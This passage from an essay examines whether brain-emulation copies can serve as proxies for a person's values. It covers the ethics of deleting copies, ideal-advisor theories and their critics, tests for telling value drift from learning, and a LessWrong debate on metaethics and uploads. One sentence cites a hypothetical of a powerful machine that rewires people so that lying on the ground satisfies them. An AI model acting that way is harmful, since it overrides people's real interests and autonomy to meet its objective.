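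Not all of the ten wrongs carry over from Emma to Ana, because Emma's makers reshape her values while Ana's operators want to preserve hers, but destruction does carry over. If each copy is a separate person, running the tree with 1.1 billion copies ends 1.1 billion lives after a day each, and putting every question to eleven copies raises the number to about 12 billion. If Ana survives as long as some version of her does, deleting a copy may be more like making her forget a day. Bradley and Saad allow that a person might survive having her memory erased, but they point out that nothing remains of a copy that its makers delete completely.

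Ana could agree to all this before the scan, and each copy would remember agreeing. But she would have agreed expecting to go home afterwards, while each copy wakes up facing deletion. The operators could ask each copy again and let her refuse, though a tree in which only the willing copies answer would represent Ana slightly less well. They could also store the copies instead of deleting them, so that it would at least be possible to run them again.

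Some of the tests raise ethical problems. An operator who disguises a repeated question, or puts copies in a colder and lonelier room to see whether their values change, is experimenting on people who may not know about it. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds.

Digital twins avoid these problems if they have no experiences. Bradley and Saad think a system deserves moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. They apply this to near-term successors of today's language models as well as to emulations.

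## When a change of mind counts as error

A copy that never changed her mind would be useless for reflection, so Ana's operators need a way to tell drift from learning. Philosophers worked on a version of this problem long before anyone proposed copying people, because many think what is good for a person depends on what an improved version of that person would want.

### Advice from a better-informed self

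People can want something only because they have the facts wrong, as Fred did when he asked for the wrong box. In the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, crazy88 and a co-author imagine someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. Her good may be whatever she would want if she knew everything relevant, but that definition leaves out some things she has reason to do. For example, someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know.

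The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed person as an adviser. He defined a person's good as what she would want her actual self to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without mistakes. The informed Ana knows when the film starts, but she would want the real Ana to look it up.

Roderick Firth had proposed a related idea in 1952, though his was about right and wrong rather than one person's good. He asked what an ideal observer would approve of, meaning an imaginary spectator who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial and calm. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), held that people have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do, and he expected all fully rational people to agree. The choice of whose brain to scan for a proxy could matter a great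 deal on Railton's account, but it hardly matters if Smith is right, because copies of any two people should then reach the same verdict once they have reasoned well enough.

Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to two intuitions. One is that a person's good must be connected to what motivates her. The other is that the motives she would have with full information are better than the ones she has in ignorance. Both support telling her about the bleach, but they can conflict when the information would turn her into someone with different motives.

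Yudkowsky's idea of a person's volition is similar. According to LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition, people who ask what is right are asking what their present way of deciding would conclude if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Someone might want green shoes banned and believe his motive is kindness. If he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would change his mind.

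In a comment on the post by crazy88 and a co-author, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might handle the bleach case. It would build a model that accurately predicts the person's decisions, replace the model's false beliefs with true ones, and run it again. The model would then choose water. This works only if the AI can separate the person's basic values from her beliefs, and Yudkowsky expected an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy.

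LessWrong's page also describes a pill that makes people want to kill. Taking it would not make killing right, because "right" refers to the result of extrapolating the mind a person has now. Someone who took the pill would want something other than what is right. By this standard, a changed copy of Ana can't justify a change by pointing to her new values. But someone still has to decide whether a given change is more like the pill or the printout.

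### Sobel's and Rosati's objections

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no theory of this kind can work. As crazy88 and the co-author present it, his main argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person can judge some lives only by experiencing them.
2. Living one life can make her unable to experience another without bias.
3. To compare all the lives open to her, the adviser would therefore have to live them one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end.
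4. A person who had gone through this might be in no state to judge the lives.

Suppose Ana could become a nun in a silent convent or a touring musician. As a musician, she couldn't find out what the convent is like for a nun by staying there for a month, because she would miss the stage, and part of the nun's peace is that she doesn't miss anything. Forgetting her life as a musician would solve that problem. But when the memories return, the adviser remembers many other lives as well, and remembering the convent alongside them may be very unlike living there.

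Sobel adds that the procedure might drive her insane. The theorist could insist on a sane adviser, but perhaps anyone enough like Ana to speak for her would go mad. An adviser who had lived the best possible lives might also see Ana's ordinary life the way people see life after a severe brain injury, and decide that she would be better off dead. Finally, the adviser's outlook would keep changing, so Ana would have a series of advisers who disagreed, with no obvious reason to prefer the one from any particular day.

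The first premise is the easiest to doubt. People often judge fairly well whether a life would suit them without having lived it, and a theory of what is good for someone may not need to rank every pair of lives. The objection is more convincing when living a life would change the person.

Rosati (1995) attacks the same theories. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. But learning what every possible life is like would change Ana's character, and so change what she cares about. The adviser's wishes might then have no connection with anything that matters to Ana, and she could reasonably ask why she should follow them. Murphy (1999) quotes a similar worry from Sobel, that the limits these theories remove help shape how people value things. Ana may love her street partly because she has only one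 life to spend somewhere, and someone who had lived on every street might not see what was special about it.

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of someone deciding whether to have an old dog put down, who would not think of consulting a godlike mind that had started out as the dog. Carlsmith asks whether humans are different and, if so, why.

crazy88 and the co-author think that a kind of parliament, based on an idea of Bostrom's, could avoid some of these problems. An AI would simulate many versions of Ana, taken from different times in her life and developed in different ways, and let them vote and make trades. With brain emulations, operators could do this literally by sending one copy to the convent and another on tour. Nobody would have to forget anything.

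However, no member of the parliament would have lived the others' lives. Suppose the musician scores a life in music at 9 out of 10 and life in the convent at 4, while the nun scores the convent at 8 and music at 3. Each life gets 12 points, but nobody knows whether the nun's 8 means as much as the musician's 9. The operators would also have to decide which versions of Ana get seats. If most of the lives she could lead would drive her mad, random selection would fill most of the seats with versions of her who had gone mad.

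A better reply is that a proxy doesn't have to define anyone's good. Sobel and Rosati attack definitions, which have to give a sensible answer in every case. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, an AI that extrapolates a person's wishes only needs to find out reasonably well what she values. S's doctors need a better guide than her relatives' guesses, not an adviser who has lived every possible life. But this reply doesn't help Christiano's 2012 proposal, because there the simulated person's verdict defines the AI's goal rather than serving as evidence of it.

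Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, suggests a limit on how far the adviser can move away from the original person. The adviser can't reasonably want Ana to want something unless she has a rational way to come to want it, so the limit depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to her. On this view, the tiny mirrored machines that "galaxy Joe" admires could hardly be good for the original Joe, who has no way to understand their appeal.

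### More than one way to improve a person

Even if an improved Ana could speak for the real one, somebody would have to choose how to improve her. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that different reasonable ways of doing this may give different answers, with nothing to show which is correct.

Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a particular slot in its memory. They could make the robot far more intelligent and check that the slot's contents hadn't changed. People have no such slot. Their values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and ways of thinking, and the process of improvement is supposed to make this mixture coherent. Nobody can check the process against a person's true values, because on these theories those values are whatever the process produces.

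Carlsmith considers three possible sources of a standard, one of which is the facts. Full information would correct a man who thinks his toy robot is a live puppy, but it is less useful to someone whose moral beliefs conflict. Carlsmith's example is a man who holds three beliefs: it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, it is fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and there is no important difference between the two cases. He has to give up at least one of these beliefs, but he might know every fact about suits and children and still not know which to give up.

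Another possible standard is the person's present opinion about how to reflect. But Ana may be as torn about that as about anything else. Telling her to use the best method is like telling people who disagree about voting rules to settle the dispute by voting under the best rule. Her opinion could also be mistaken. If her favourite method implied that she should abandon something she cherished, she might sensibly conclude that the method was flawed.

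The remaining option is to use the method that an improved Ana would choose, but this is circular. It is also too easy to satisfy, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably recommend the brainwashing.

Ana could always imagine a more careful process than the one she chose. If ten copies check each step of her reasoning for a thousand years, she might wonder why not a hundred copies, or a million years. The same question arises for HCH, the tree of copies, since somebody has to decide how long each copy thinks.

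Defenders can reply that the different processes might all produce much the same verdict, but nobody knows whether they would. If someone with firm convictions relies on that assumption, she risks giving up those convictions for a verdict that depends on which process she picked.

They can also accept some vagueness. There are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs a bald person must have. Hardly any plausible version of Ana would want to devote her life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for her, even if those versions disagreed about how much animal suffering matters. This is a good reply, but it helps least with the difficult questions that people would most want a proxy to answer.

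Carlsmith prefers to treat improved versions of himself as advisers whom he can choose to follow or ignore. He imagines a ghost of himself that can visit any place or time and has endless patience but is no cleverer than he is. He would trust this ghost a great deal, but less if it founded a civilisation of ghosts whose interests he could no longer understand. Past some point, he thinks, deferring to them would mean deciding what to value rather than discovering what he already valued. Ana could make such a decision before her scan by saying which kinds of reflection she would accept as representing her, but S no longer can.

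### Four tests and three copies

Operators could apply four tests to a copy's change of mind:

1. The original would accept the change beforehand, if somebody described it and its cause to her.
2. The changed copy accepts it afterwards.
3. Copies that start in different conditions come to agree on it.
4. Nobody manipulated the copy, and her mind did not break down.

Suppose Ana believes that boiling mussels alive is wrong, and three copies of her drop this belief. The first reads new research showing beyond reasonable doubt that mussels can't feel anything. The second spends two hundred years alone and gradually stops caring about the pain of any creature she can't see. The third reads a philosopher who argues that only beings with plans for the future can be wronged, and when she later reads the case for caring about pain, she finds it sentimental. A fourth copy reads the same two works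 in the opposite order and still thinks boiling mussels alive is wrong.

| Test | Learned a fact | Long isolation | Order of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accepts it beforehand | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Copy accepts it afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies from different conditions agree | Yes | No | No |
| No manipulation or breakdown | Yes | No | Yes |

The first copy's change of mind counts as learning by every test. The real Ana objects to boiling mussels because she thinks it hurts them, so she would agree that the research would change her mind. Copies in other rooms, with other reading lists, would also drop the belief once they saw the research.

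The isolated copy has drifted. Ana would be alarmed to hear how it had changed, and copies that have company keep the belief. But if the operators had kept every copy alone, a change that Ana would have hated might have passed the third test.

The copy who read the philosopher first is the difficult case. Nothing went wrong with her thinking, and Ana would have been happy for her to read both works, but not for the order to decide what she believed. The copy who kept the belief fails the third test for the same reason, so the test can't show which of them is mistaken. The operators could give a hundred copies the works in random order and report how many kept the belief. If 55 did, they should report that Ana's considered view is unsettled, much as a person with a p of 0.55 has no settled view today.

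The three copies agree about mussels, but the first would still be horrified by cruelty to a dog, while the other two might see nothing wrong with it. An operator who looked only at their judgement about mussels would miss this difference.

The first test has a weakness too, because it can reject real improvements. A new student from a conservative family at Bennington College in the 1930s might have been dismayed to hear how she would vote in her final year, but her dismay alone wouldn't show that college had corrupted her. Yudkowsky's Fred couldn't usefully comment on a conclusion that took years of teaching to understand, and Shemmer's limit might exclude such a conclusion too.

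Operators might try to get around this by having each copy approve only the next small step. Suppose Ana's view of animals moves one point a century on a ten-point scale, and each century's copy would accept a change of one point but not of three. Every copy approves its step, but after five centuries the view has moved five points, a change the original would have refused.

The fourth test requires some account of manipulation. Carlsmith suggests that persuasion looks suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as when an orator could talk people into anything. But people become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and nobody has manipulated them. His imaginary novel that turns readers into egoists raises the opposite problem, because its effect does depend on its content. LessWrong's page would separate valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds" by conditions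 that the person herself would endorse. That seems reasonable, but it makes the fourth test depend on the first.

### Why approval afterwards proves little

All three copies passed the second test, although only one had clearly learned something. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes a more extreme case. A very powerful machine built to satisfy as many human desires as possible might rewire people so that lying quietly on the ground satisfied them completely. If asked afterwards, they would presumably say they were content.

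The exchange about changing values in the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* depended on this test. The commenter guessed that about 70% of the apparent agreement is close to a tautology, because people naturally value what they now value, and that another 20% comes from a tendency to justify past decisions and remember oneself as more consistent than one was. The commenter credited the remaining 10% to the earlier self. Wyeth replied that "past me endorses current me."

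Wyeth's reply shifts from the second test to the first. If his past self would have approved, that is good evidence that he has not gone astray. But the present Wyeth is reporting this from memory, and he has the new values. The commenter's percentages are guesses, so they don't establish how often people are right about this.

Bayes' rule shows how little the second test contributes. Suppose 99% of copies whose values have improved approve of the change afterwards, and so do 95% of copies whose values have got worse. Approval then multiplies the odds of improvement by

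0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

An operator who started at 50% would end at 51%. If the original would instead accept 80% of the improvements beforehand but only 10% of the changes for the worse, her acceptance would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the operator's estimate from 50% to 89%.

Disapproval is more informative. With the same made-up figures, 1% of improved copies regret the change and 5% of the others do, so regret multiplies the odds that something went wrong by five. But the old values aren't necessarily better. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a person who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. She will regret either choice, so her regret doesn't show which would have been better.

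Wyeth can't ask his past self, but the operators of an emulation can put the question to a fresh copy.

### If there are moral truths, and if there are none

The tests compare Ana's copies with Ana and with one another. Whether they can also detect moral mistakes depends on what moral claims are about and whether anything makes them true, which are questions of metaethics. Wei Dai, who has written about metaethics on LessWrong for many years, pressed this point in the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*.

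Wyeth suggested that it may be impossible to build a smarter agent that wants exactly what a person wants unless the agent is an emulation of that person. Wei Dai replied that this depends on whether there are facts about how to turn someone's vague and conflicting attitudes into definite preferences. If there are no such facts, running the person may be the only way to find out what she would come to prefer. If there are, another kind of AI might discover them and apply them to her, while her emulation might never do so because it lacked the philosophical ability or had no interest in the question. In that case, an emulation might be unable to serve many people's true preferences perfectly.

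The same problem arises if there are truths about right and wrong. Suppose it is true that only beings with plans for the future can be wronged. Then the copy who read the philosopher first has found the truth, and the copy who kept the belief has made a mistake, although no test distinguishes them. The isolated copy is right about mussels by luck. Copies from every room might also agree on something false, and the original might fully approve, if nobody with Ana's mind could see the error.

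If there are no moral truths, a change can be a mistake only by some standard that Ana already holds. She cares about the facts and about keeping her sanity, so by her standards the first copy's change is acceptable and the isolated copy's is a mistake. But her standards may not favor either order of reading two books. In that case neither reader has made an error, and each, by thinking the question through, settles something about her values that Ana had left open. Someone who ran only one of them would get a definite answer, but the reading order would have partly determined it.

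Wyeth leans towards this second view. He told Wei Dai that human values are vague and perhaps as complicated as the mind that holds them, so working them out pretty much requires running that mind. He wasn't sure that one person's values always end up the same, and guessed that this depends on the surroundings.

Letting a copy of Ana deliberate doesn't avoid the issue, because the right kind of deliberation depends on whether there are moral truths. If there are, careful thought would be her best route to them. Someone looking for them should welcome arguments that might overturn everything she believes, and should want different people to check the result. If there aren't, careful thought would settle her values, but someone who only wants to know what she values has much more reason to stop before the copy becomes too unlike her.

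Wei Dai asked whether anyone should base a plan for AI on one metaethical position when philosophers disagree so widely and seem unlikely to agree in time. Wyeth answered that his plan didn't depend on one. If some uploads could discover the truth, or build something that could, they would have time to do so once the immediate danger from AI had passed. He suggested choosing the first few groups for their philosophical competence. Wei Dai objected that such people are far more likely than average to be atheists, so many others would oppose the plan because the uploads didn't represent them. He would prefer to pause AI development until people understand much better how to make progress in philosophy.

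Wyeth's selection might produce better moral thinkers, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to know what Ana thinks. The dispute matters much less in S's case, because her family wants to know what she would decide about artificial feeding after perhaps a week of discussion, and a week is unlikely to change her so much that she wouldn't recognise herself.
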